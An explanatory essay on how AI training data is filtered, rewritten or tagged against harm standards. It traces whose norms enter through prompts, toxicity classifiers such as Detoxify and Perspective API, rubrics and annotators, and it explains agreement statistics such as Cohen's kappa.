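# Whose norms are encoded when AI training data is rewritten against one harm standard

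## How training text is rewritten for safety

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the main stage of training, called pre-training. In this stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it whenever it makes mistakes. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished model works. What it knows and much of how it writes depend on the text it learned from, and text from the internet includes a good deal of abuse.

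Developers have mostly dealt with harmful text by deleting it before training or by blocking harmful answers afterwards. Some instead now use one language model to rewrite harmful passages into acceptable ones, then train a new model on the rewritten text. All of these methods require a harm standard, a rule for deciding which text is harmful and how harmful it is. The standard may be a written rubric, a prompt (an instruction given to a language model) or a classifier (a program that assigns texts to categories).

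### Four places to intervene

A tenant might write on a forum, "My landlord is a stingy old goat who hasn't fixed the boiler since March." The sentence insults one man, partly for his age, but it also contains a fact that other tenants might want to know. Its target group, meaning the people a text is about or directed at, could be landlords or old people, and the sentence looks worse if the target group is old people.

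Filtering removes text from the training data. A filter that flags the sentence will usually discard the whole forum page, including the text about the boiler. Filtering methods vary widely. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of strategy, including lists of forbidden words, website blacklists and classifiers for toxic language. Some developers said only that they had applied their own safety policy. Filters can also remove much less than a page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads text. A filter of this kind could remove "stingy old goat" and keep the text about the boiler. Using medical knowledge as a stand-in for something a developer might not want a model to have,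 they found that token filtering suppressed the unwanted ability as well as document filtering did, and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

Rewriting replaces a text with a version, usually written by a language model, that meets the harm standard. An angry tenant's complaint might become "My landlord hasn't fixed the boiler since March." A model trained on this version learns about the boiler but not that the tenant was angry. Rewriting is attractive because it keeps useful information that a filter would have thrown away.

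Tagging leaves the text unchanged and adds a marker that labels it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) insert a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in passages they have scored as unsafe, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe ones. The model still learns from the tenant's sentence, including the insult, but with a warning attached. It comes to associate the token with that sort of language. When the model later generates text, a search procedure estimates at each step how likely the token is to follow each possible continuation, and discards the half with the highest probability.

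Filtering, rewriting and tagging are source-level interventions: they change the training data before the model learns from it. An output filter, also called a guardrail, checks or blocks what a finished model receives or says. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a useful distinction here between an AI model, the program that learned from data, and an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a user interface or content filters. An output filter belongs to the system. If it is the only safeguard, the model learns from the tenant's sentence unaltered, and the filter matters only when a user types something similar or the model is about to produce it. (Developers also adjust a model's behaviour after pre-training, with further examples and rewards. That stage needs a harm standard too, but it leaves the original body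 of text alone.)

Developers can combine these practices, as Maini and colleagues do by filtering, rewriting and tagging within a single pipeline. It is harder to tell how common each practice is among commercial developers, since many describe their filters in a sentence or two and some not at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering before training, lists several leading developers that have publicly mentioned removing harmful content. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated steps to "detect, remove, or redact" content and the exclusion of sexual material, but does not give the criteria for either.

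### A rewriter, a test and a distance

The general form of rewriting comes from *Generative Data Refinement*, a 2025 paper by Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wanted, in part, to increase the supply of training text. Training sets are growing faster than the public web, while a much larger stock of text written by users goes unused because it contains private details, abuse or copyrighted material. Developers could train on that text if a model could clean it.

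Call the original dataset *D* and the texts in it *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The formulation has three parts:

- a rewriter *g*, in practice a language model with a prompt, which takes a text *x*ᵢ and produces a new text *y*ᵢ;
- a test *h*, which returns 1 if a text satisfies the chosen criterion and 0 if it does not;
- a distance Δ(*x*, *y*), which measures how far a rewritten text has moved from its original.

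For each *x*ᵢ in *D*, the rewriter should produce a *y*ᵢ for which *h*(*y*ᵢ) = 1 while keeping Δ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) as small as possible. The new texts make up the refined dataset *D*′, which replaces *D* in training. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting takes, at worst, roughly a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data, although developers can reuse the rewritten data in later runs.

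The criterion behind *h* can be anything a procedure can check. Jiang and colleagues give spelling mistakes as one example, and their experiments cover private information and toxic language. People often disagree about whether a remark is offensive but rarely about whether a string of digits is somebody's passport number. Both judgments are written as a function that returns 0 or 1, so a contested moral judgment can enter the procedure in the same form as a spelling check.

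Norms therefore enter mainly through *h*, which determines both which texts need rewriting and how much they have to change. An ideal rewriter would leave unchanged any text that already passes, because that text is its own nearest acceptable version. When a text fails, the rewriter can stop as soon as the result passes. If the test compares a harm score with a cut-off and the developer makes the cut-off stricter, a filter would also delete the texts that fall between the old and new cut-offs. An ideal rewriter would have to alter those texts and also move the ones it had already rewritten further from the originals.

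The norms encoded in the rewriting model also affect the training data, because many different texts pass any given test. Both "My landlord hasn't fixed the boiler since March" and "I am frustrated that my landlord has been slow to arrange a repair" would pass almost any test. Both drop the charge of stinginess, but the second also loses the date and puts the complaint into the language of a customer-service form. Since *h* gives both a 1, it can't be used to choose between them. Which one ends up in the training data depends on what the rewriting model learned in training about how a reasonable person complains.

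Measuring distance is no more neutral, since it requires treating some losses as larger than others. If closeness means shared words, the best rewrite may be "My landlord is a stingy man who hasn't fixed the boiler since March", which keeps the accusation. If it means shared facts, the sentence about the boiler alone is nearly perfect, because nobody took "goat" literally. But the tenant may have been trying to shame the landlord in front of other tenants, and a measure that included this purpose would place every polite version far from the original.

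Jiang and colleagues leave Δ unspecified, and they compute no distance for individual rewrites in their experiment on toxic text. They prompt the model to make each text inoffensive while keeping its facts and as much of its detail as possible, then use a separate classifier to score the toxicity of the whole dataset. The formula is therefore an ideal that a single prompt approximates. It still helps identify the choices, because using such a prompt involves making all three at once, partly through its wording and partly through how the model interprets "inoffensive".

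### How a harm classifier is made

When the test is a separate program, it is usually a harm classifier. The best-known one is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stay active until December 31, 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. They found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 in which researchers used it to filter training data and 61 in which they used it to evaluate language models.

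Making such a classifier starts with a definition and annotators, the people (or now often models) who label texts. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The annotators in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a 2022 study of rater identity, used nearly the same definition and chose from four labels: very toxic, toxic, unsure and not toxic. The standard can shift even at this stage. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's public definition requires a comment to meet both conditions, whereas the scheme behind its training labels required only one. The tenant's sentence is rude but unlikely to drive anyone out of a tenants' forum, so it is acceptable under the published definition and toxic under the one used for the labels.

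Developers must then decide how to use annotators' conflicting labels. If two of four annotators call the tenant's sentence toxic, the label distribution, meaning the share of annotators who gave each label, is one half and one half. Most pipelines reduce this distribution to a majority label, the single label chosen by vote, which requires a rule for ties. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites in which about two thirds of the comments have exactly four raters. It counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters do, so the tenant's sentence would get the same label as one that all four raters called toxic. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) explains that Jigsaw's own competition data keeps the fraction of raters who objected but applies a cutoff of 0.5 for evaluation. A developer can also train a classifier on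 the fraction itself, known as a soft label, in which case the target for the tenant's sentence would be 0.5 instead of 1.

Next, a model learns from the labelled examples by adjusting its internal connections until its scores come close to the labels. It can then score any number of texts that no annotator has seen. A Perspective score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of people would object, nor does it measure how bad the comment is. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion unlike that of any ordinary collection of text.

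Somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful. If the tenant's sentence scores 0.6, it fails at a threshold of 0.5 and passes at 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose a figure such as 0.7 ad hoc and did not always report it. The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to lose harmless text or to keep harmful text, which technical skill alone cannot settle. Maini and colleagues openly chose to let through as little unsafe text as possible, accepting that some harmless text would be caught. They run two classifiers over each passage and keep the higher score.

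Their labels also came from a language model, as labels increasingly do, which changes whose reactions the classifier learns. Yue and Vance compared Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with human raters on comments that the human majority had called non-toxic. Haiku flagged 12% of the comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. In one of their examples, Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". No rubric lists addressing someone directly as a harm, so a developer who used such labels would adopt a norm that nobody had proposed.

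Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard, take a written policy as a prompt each time they run. This makes the standard easier to read and change. It also moves the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, as Hartmann and colleagues observe.

A tenant may consider the sentence about the goat to be fair comment, while an elderly reader may consider it one more sneer at the old. Both can be well informed and sincere. Disagreement that persists among informed people who argue in good faith is called reasonable disagreement. We would expect it if value pluralism is true, meaning that there are several genuine values which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. The test *h* still has to return one digit for the sentence, and that digit determines what text the next model is trained on. This raises the question of whose judgments *h* encodes when it is a single rule.

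## Where a rewriting pipeline gets its harm standard

Few rewriting pipelines take their harm standard from a single source. Three are documented in enough detail to trace their standards: HSPD, Generative Data Refinement and Safety Pretraining. The researchers behind each wrote their own prompt or rubric, but models and classifiers trained by other people determined much of what it meant in practice. All three standards also trace back, by different routes, to comments that Jigsaw asked crowd-workers to rate in the late 2010s.

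### A prompt, a hateful model and a ranking

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), a method from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to rewrite a dataset of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion.

The harm standard starts with a prompt that instructs the rewriter, a small model from the Qwen2.5 family, to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". The prompt doesn't specify which country's law or which humans' values. Its one worked example changes "this is a terrible fact" to "this is a bad fact", which suggests that the harm lies in strong wording.

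Next comes contrastive decoding, which steers the rewriter away from the preferences of another model. Shao and colleagues train an even smaller Qwen model on the hate speech itself, so that it becomes good at predicting hateful text. Before the rewriter picks its next token, both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the procedure measures the gap δ between the two sets of probabilities. A formula converts the gap into a strength α between 0 and 1:

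α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The procedure then lowers the scores of the tokens that the hateful model scores highest relative to the rewriter. A larger α penalises more tokens, and each one more heavily. After "My landlord is a stingy old", for example, the procedure might choose "man" instead of "goat".

The harm standard in this step is whatever is more typical of one hate speech dataset than of Qwen's ordinary prose, and nobody writes a separate definition of harm. That covers slurs, but it could also cover slang, misspellings and the names of the groups people target with hate speech.

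The last step is a ranking. The rewriter produces 18 candidates for each text, three at each of six temperatures (settings that control how much chance enters the choice of words). For an original text *a* and a candidate *y*, the pipeline computes

Score(*a*, *y*) = λ(1 − *t*(*y*)) + (1 − λ)*s*(*a*, *y*)

Here *t*(*y*) is a toxicity score between 0 and 1 from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and *s*(*a*, *y*) is the similarity in meaning between the two texts, estimated by another Qwen model. The weight λ is 0.5. The candidate with the highest combined score replaces the original.

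In terms of the general formula for rewriting, 1 − *s* is the distance Δ, but there is no pass-or-fail test *h*, so the best of 18 candidates goes into the dataset however toxic it is. The choice of λ also encodes a norm. Suppose "My landlord is a stingy man who hasn't fixed the boiler since March" had a toxicity of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.92, while a version mentioning only the boiler had 0.02 and 0.80. With λ at 0.5, the boiler-only version scores higher, at 0.89 to 0.76. With λ below 0.24, the full sentence would score higher, and the tenant's charge of stinginess would be kept.

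Shao and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, an old OpenAI model, on 640 of the rewritten texts. They then had it continue statements about various social groups, 25 times each, and measured the share of statements with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 on Detoxify. This share, called the toxicity probability, fell from 0.54 for the untreated model to 0.18 after training. (The paper's abstract gives the fall as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best rival methods.) For statements about disability, a category absent from the rewritten data, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

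### The people behind Detoxify

Unitary, a content moderation company, built Detoxify using data from three public competitions in which Jigsaw invited developers to train better toxicity classifiers. One competition used comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. According to Perspective API's list of its datasets, 5,000 crowd-workers rated about 160,000 of them. Another used some two million comments from Civil Comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* reports that 3 to 10 people rated most of these comments, and thousands rated a few. The third competition, on multilingual classification, combined the two sets.

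Unitary's staff give the instructions in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. The instructions nearly match Jigsaw's published definition, except that they describe a toxic comment as "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion" or give up on sharing a view. "Very toxic" meant hateful or aggressive and very likely to have that effect. Jigsaw's slides for the Data Council conference also phrase the question as what would make "you" leave.

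Jigsaw's public definition has "people" where the question to raters had "you", which turns a report of one person's reaction into a claim about readers in general. Raters who differ in sensitivity can all answer truthfully and still give opposite labels. Leaving is also a doubtful sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that the posts had kept some readers engaged.

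VentureBeat explains that the aim was a model that predicts how likely somebody is to find a comment toxic. Its predictions reflect people who resemble the raters, and Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for not documenting the demographics of Perspective's annotators. Jigsaw did release individual ratings for Civil Comments. It also suggested that weighting raters by background or expertise might improve accuracy, but left that for later.

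One competition aimed to stop classifiers from treating the mere mention of a group as toxic. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the documentation of a Detoxify model, explains that the competition's bias measure included only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set. Nine qualified: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. Old people were not included, so the measure would not have detected a classifier that had learned to treat the word "old" as a sign of toxicity.

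A single word can also change a Detoxify score drastically. Its makers report in Scientific American that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7%, while the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%. Raters had presumably seen the word aimed mostly at people, but here it describes an essay. A pipeline that rewards low Detoxify scores encourages removing the word whether it insults a person or describes a thing.

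### One classifier as selector and grader

Detoxify is used both to help select HSPD's rewrites and to grade the model trained on them. Each Detoxify score can be treated as a text's real toxicity plus some error, so selecting for low scores favours both mild texts and texts whose toxicity Detoxify underestimates. The new model learns from both. Detoxify tends to make the same errors when it grades the model's output, so toxicity that was underestimated during selection is likely to be missing from the results.

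One of HSPD's published rewrites turns a claim that Jews are in charge, which used a slur for Jews, into "the Jews have taken control". This removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory. If Detoxify underestimates the toxicity of politely worded conspiracy theories, a model that learned to repeat them would look detoxified. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity with Perspective API, which researchers have used to label data, filter training text and grade the resulting models. A model that shares Perspective's biases does well when Perspective grades it "because the errors are in the standard itself".

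Judging by HSPD's own results, selection by Detoxify probably accounts for less than a third of the total fall in toxicity. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with components removed, the prompt alone lowered the toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.48. Adding contrastive decoding lowered it to 0.26, before Detoxify was used to choose rewrites. Ranking three candidates at one temperature then raised it slightly, to 0.28, presumably because half of the ranking score rewards similarity to a hateful original. The full version, with 18 candidates, lowered it to 0.18.

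All of these figures are still Detoxify scores. Shao and colleagues also counted "toxic" word stems in what the model wrote after training and found that they had become 40% rarer. But they compiled the list automatically from the 50 most distinctive words in the hate speech dataset. Besides slurs and obscenities, it contains "gay", "black", "jews", "love" and "think", so a model that wrote "gay" less often would count as improved. Human readers could provide an independent check, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a systematic human evaluation.

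### What Gemini finds inoffensive

Jiang and colleagues tried Generative Data Refinement on text from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for racist and sexist posts. They sampled 100,000 threads, took one message and one reply from each, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite every pair. They instructed the model to list any true facts in the exchange, turn each fact into a question and answer, and rewrite the text in "a neutral, inoffensive form" that kept the "colloquial flavor" of the messages and added no opinions or commentary. The prompt does not define "toxic", "offensive" or "neutral".

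The definitions come from Gemini's earlier training, and its rewrites can sound much like an AI assistant. When one poster swears at two others and tells them to study electric motors, Gemini's version begins "I disagree with your assessment." Another poster accuses someone of wanting to be "swarmed by foreigners". In Gemini's version, that person seems "concerned about immigration", which reverses the accusation, and the reply opens with "I understand your concern."

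Deciding what counts as a fact also takes judgment. The prompt gives the high cost of living in New York as an example, and Gemini listed as a fact that people generally consider California's weather good. The rewrite must keep the statements on the list of facts, while other content is less strongly protected. Gemini therefore decides both what is offensive and what is true enough to keep.

Jiang and colleagues scored the 4chan posts with Perspective API and found that rewriting lowered the mean toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13. They also had Gemini invent 100,000 exchanges, on topics such as geocaching and antique mirrors, which scored 0.14, slightly higher than the rewritten posts. This comparison makes Gemini's manner of conversation the benchmark for clean text.

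This design is sounder than HSPD's in one respect, since Perspective had no part in choosing the rewrites. But Perspective and Gemini 1.5 Pro may be less independent than they seem. Both come from Google, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter training data, which may or may not include Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Perspective and Detoxify also both rely on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

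Perspective's scores are hard to interpret. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scores only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw has retrained it without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Human readers often disagree with Perspective too. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only half of the participants agreed with it about content it had rated 90% likely to be toxic. The fall from 0.19 to 0.13 is good evidence that the posts moved towards what Perspective accepts, but it doesn't show how much less they would offend any particular reader.

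### A scale from 0 to 5

Maini and colleagues wrote their own rubric for Safety Pretraining and published it in full. Under this rubric, the scorer gives each text the highest score that applies, and that score determines what happens to the text.

| Score | Some of what earns it | What becomes of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful language, no adult themes or violence | It stays as it is |
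| 1 | "Damn" and "hell", references to alcohol, mild romance | A model rewrites it |
| 2 | Sarcasm, minor insults, mild medical or legal advice without professional endorsement, brief mentions of political or religious beliefs | A model rewrites it |
| 3 | Stereotypes, suggestive themes, brief mentions of weapons, crime or self-harm | A model rewrites it |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, encouragement of self-harm | It becomes a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a request, and then a moral lesson |
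| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts | The same as for 4 |

Many communities would score these things differently. For many Muslims, Jews and Christians, "God willing" is ordinary politeness, but on a literal reading it scores 2, the same as a minor insult, because it is a brief, indirect mention of a religious belief. Some of the same people might think 1 is too low for a cheerful story about drinking. In a support group, "I haven't cut myself since March" is good news, but as a brief mention of self-harm it scores 3, the same as a prejudiced remark about a social group. A farmer's mention of his shotgun would also score 3. Mild medical advice without a doctor's backing scores 2, though people who cannot afford a doctor may depend on it.

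The rubric's worked example is a sentence proposing that "we should overthrow the government because they are all corrupt". It scores 4, on the grounds that it expresses extremist beliefs and advocates something illegal. The example doesn't specify which government. An exile from a dictatorship might give the sentence a 0, and so might an admirer of the American Declaration of Independence, which asserts a people's right to abolish a government that abuses them. Someone who has lived through a civil war might well agree with the 4. Overthrowing the government is illegal almost everywhere, so a standard based on legality protects bad governments as well as good ones. HSPD's prompt, which specifies "legal" content, has a similar problem.

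Maini and colleagues attribute the labels to GPT-4 in their abstract and call the examples "expert-annotated" in one passage, but in their detailed account they name GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They treated its scores as the correct answers when comparing other classifiers. One of the two classifiers they chose was also trained on 3,000 comments labeled toxic in Jigsaw's data, so the crowd-workers had some influence on the harm standard too.

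Harm scores depend heavily on the choice of labelling model. Given the same rubric, Meta's Llama models often assigned 4 or 5 to texts that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The article jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball sending radiation at people. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, citing "illegal activity".

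Maini and colleagues therefore chose a larger Qwen model for the scoring but Llama-3.1-8B to write the replacements. A model that scores text poorly may still rewrite it well. However, Llama is prompted to put a warning before or after anything sensitive, and its scores suggest that it classifies a great deal of text as sensitive.

The rewriting templates add a norm about the audience. Their formats are a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a talk, a conversation between parent and child, a chat between two friends and a YouTube Kids video. Nearly all of them specify an audience of middle school pupils, about 11 to 14 years old, and several require every sentence to be safe even out of context. Under this rubric, the tenant's remark about the stingy old goat would score 2 as a minor insult, or 3 if the scorer took it as prejudiced against old people. With either score, it might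 be rewritten as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why some people get upset with their landlords.

Maini and colleagues used a script for a teacher because it kept more of the facts than their earlier prompts, which asked for a summary or a rephrasing with a disclaimer and produced text that left out important details. They also compare training a model to bringing up a child, who first meets difficult subjects in a supervised setting, and they report that their finished models were harder to misuse. But adults write and read most of the web, and if a model's training data covers alcohol, religion and politics largely through lessons for twelve-year-olds, the model may learn to talk about them that way.

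### Who sets which norm

A harm standard passes through several hands, and each of them can change it while the others do nothing.

| Layer | HSPD | Generative Data Refinement | Safety Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the rubric or prompt | The researchers ("human values") | The researchers ("inoffensive") | The researchers (0 to 5) |
| Human annotators | Jigsaw's crowd-workers, through Detoxify | None for the rewriting; Jigsaw's, through Perspective, for the grading | Reviewers of a small sample; Jigsaw's crowd-workers for some toxic examples |
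| Labelling model | Detoxify | None | GPT-4o-mini, then a Qwen model and a smaller classifier |
| Rewriting model | Qwen2.5, steered away from a hateful model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Threshold | None; λ = 0.5 instead | None | Rewriting from 1, refusal from 4 |
| Grader | Detoxify | Perspective API | A separate classifier for safety, GPT-4o-mini for helpfulness |

If Maini and colleagues had kept their rubric but let Llama-3.1-8B apply it, the article about sunglasses would have become material for a refusal. If they had kept the rubric and the labels but only rewritten texts scoring 2 or higher, "damn" and mentions of an occasional glass of wine would have stayed in the training data. Replacing Llama with Gemini as the rewriter would not have changed which texts needed rewriting, but the results might have sounded quite different. So the question of whose norms are encoded usually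 has several answers. A complaint that religious belief scores 2 concerns the people who wrote the rubric, but they could do little about a complaint over the "stupid essay", which concerns Jigsaw's labels and what Detoxify learned from them.

The grader's influence is less direct because it doesn't change the training text, but it helps determine which methods look successful, and so which ones other developers are likely to copy. GPT-4o-mini had both kinds of influence in Safety Pretraining, where it labelled the data and later judged whether the models were too quick to refuse harmless requests. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, helped improve the rewriting prompts and wrote example answers for them. A preference shared by the two models could have affected the results at several points without appearing in the rubric.

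Defenders of Safety Pretraining can reply that a written rubric is at least open to inspection, which is a considerable advantage. Maini and colleagues printed theirs, so anyone can read that a brief mention of religious belief scores 2 and argue about it. They also released their classifier and rewritten data. Nothing comparable exists for Gemini's idea of "inoffensive", so outsiders have to infer it from Gemini's rewrites.

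Inspecting the rubric isn't enough to predict what will happen to a given text, since the sunglasses scored 0 or 4 under the same rubric depending on which model applied it. A reader would also need the scores, preferably next to the original texts and their replacements. Still, an exile who objects to the rubric's example about overthrowing the government can change its score from 4 to 0 and run the scoring again, if she can pay for the computing. She couldn't do this if Gemini softened the same sentence, because there would be no line for her to change.

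## Disagreement about harm: error, ambiguity or difference in values

Annotators may disagree about whether the tenant's sentence about the stingy old goat is toxic because some were careless, because they read the sentence differently, or because they have different views of what is harmful. What a developer should do depends partly on the cause. A developer can correct a careless label and can often clear up an ambiguity by reading the rest of the page, but neither step removes a difference in values.

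### Telling the sources apart

An annotator who has already read 300 comments that day might notice only the boiler and click "not toxic". If she would have called the sentence toxic after reading it properly, her label is no evidence of what she believes. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) calls such slips errors and distinguishes them from "human label variation", which arises even when people give their best judgment.

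Careful annotators can also disagree because a text is ambiguous. "Old goat" can mean a cantankerous old man or a lecherous one, so two people with identical ideas of harm may label the sentence differently if only one thinks the tenant is alleging sexual misconduct. Often the annotators lack context that would settle the meaning. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it.

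Other annotators may agree that the tenant is mocking the landlord's age and still disagree about whether that is harmful. One thinks such jokes add to the contempt that old people already face, while another thinks a man who leaves his tenants without heating deserves the mockery. They might still disagree even if they knew more about the landlord.

A developer can distinguish error, ambiguity and differences in values by going back to the annotators. The first step is to ask them the same question again, once they have had time to forget their answers. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring how often an annotator's earlier and later labels agree. If an annotator changes her label, the original may have been a slip. Annotators who keep their labels can then write down what they think the sentence means. If their readings differ, and they agree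 on a label once told which reading is right, the cause was ambiguity. If they agree on the meaning and still choose different labels, they probably differ in values.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried the first step on a task unrelated to harm: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written which. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Because they could see one another's explanations, some may have rejected their own after being persuaded by a colleague, even though they had made no slip. Still, the result suggests that most of the original labels were considered judgments.

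In *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit comments (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators recorded what each comment implied and later reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments together. Before the review, they had all given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of these comments, depending on the question (one question was whom the comment was about). After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. One comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was a punishment from God. One annotator had recorded the implication that Turkish Muslims had come to harm, while the others had recorded that President Erdoğan or his government had behaved badly. In the review, they agreed that the comment implied both.

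Schouten and colleagues call most of the remaining disagreements "subjective", usually meaning that the annotators interpreted the comment differently, which is closer to ambiguity than to a clash of values. They reviewed only comments whose toxicity the annotators already agreed on, so the review could not show how often people dispute whether a comment is harmful at all.

Annotators don't reliably report ambiguity. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for a pair of sentences but chose only one in 83% of their responses. Each person tends to settle on one reading, so the ambiguity shows only when somebody compares different people's readings.

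Going back to annotators is expensive, so some researchers look for patterns in the labels instead. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) treat an annotator as unreliable if she regularly disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other annotator. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers, but the labels of someone with a sincere and very unusual view would show much the same pattern, so she could be misjudged as unreliable. The statistical model in *NUTMEG* (2025) reduces this risk for views that a group shares. It estimates how competent each annotator is and whether groups consistently label differently, so it can discount spam and still preserve a group's shared view.

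Evidence suggests that carelessness is not the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was dominant. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) also found that labels on low-agreement examples were not random and still helped to train classifiers.

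*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) lists vague instructions as another source of variation, alongside annotators and texts. For example, annotators could disagree about the tenant's sentence if nobody told them whether it had to meet both conditions in Jigsaw's definition of toxicity or only one. A developer who knows the answer can add it to the instructions, but a developer who doesn't is leaving annotators to settle a question of values without telling them they are doing so.

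### What an agreement statistic measures

Researchers usually summarise disagreement in a single number. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 100 texts:

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Ana: harmless | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 70 texts, but some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random. Ana calls 40% of the texts harmful and Ben 30%. If their choices were unrelated, both would say "harmful" 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3) and both "harmless" 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7), which gives an expected agreement of 54%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they actually cover:

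κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. Ana and Ben disagree on 30% of the texts. Of their 200 labels, 70 are "harmful" and 130 are "harmless", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 45.7% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.457, or about 0.34. This is nearly the same as kappa here, but alpha can also handle missing labels and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others, such as Safety Pretraining's scores from 0 to 5.

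Both calculations use only the labels. The 30 disputed texts might be ones that Ana or Ben labelled in a hurry, jokes that they understood differently, or insults to old people that only one of them minds. If the counts in the table are the same, kappa is 0.35 in all three cases.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement corrected for chance fell to 0.22 when a new annotator joined for the third round. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, whereas the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the instructions or had a broader idea of what stigmatises people. The statistic is compatible with either explanation, so a developer who dismissed the newcomer as unreliable would be assuming that the difference was an error.

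Kappa can also be low when annotators rarely disagree. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), which concerns Myanmar, describes a batch of 100 posts containing one example of hate speech. If one annotator finds it and the other labels every post harmless, they agree on 99 posts. Kappa is still 0, because the second annotator never uses the "hate speech" label, so chance alone would also produce 99% agreement. Partly for reasons like this, published kappas are hard to compare. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites values from 0.19 to 0.982 and observes that yes-or-no schemes typically score higher than complex ones.

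High agreement can also mislead. People may give the same label for different reasons, as *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found in about 13% of its data, again on sentence pairs. They may also be guessing what the client wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes crowd-workers who suppress their own judgment because platforms refuse to pay for answers that deviate from instructions. Their labels would show high agreement even if their judgments differed.

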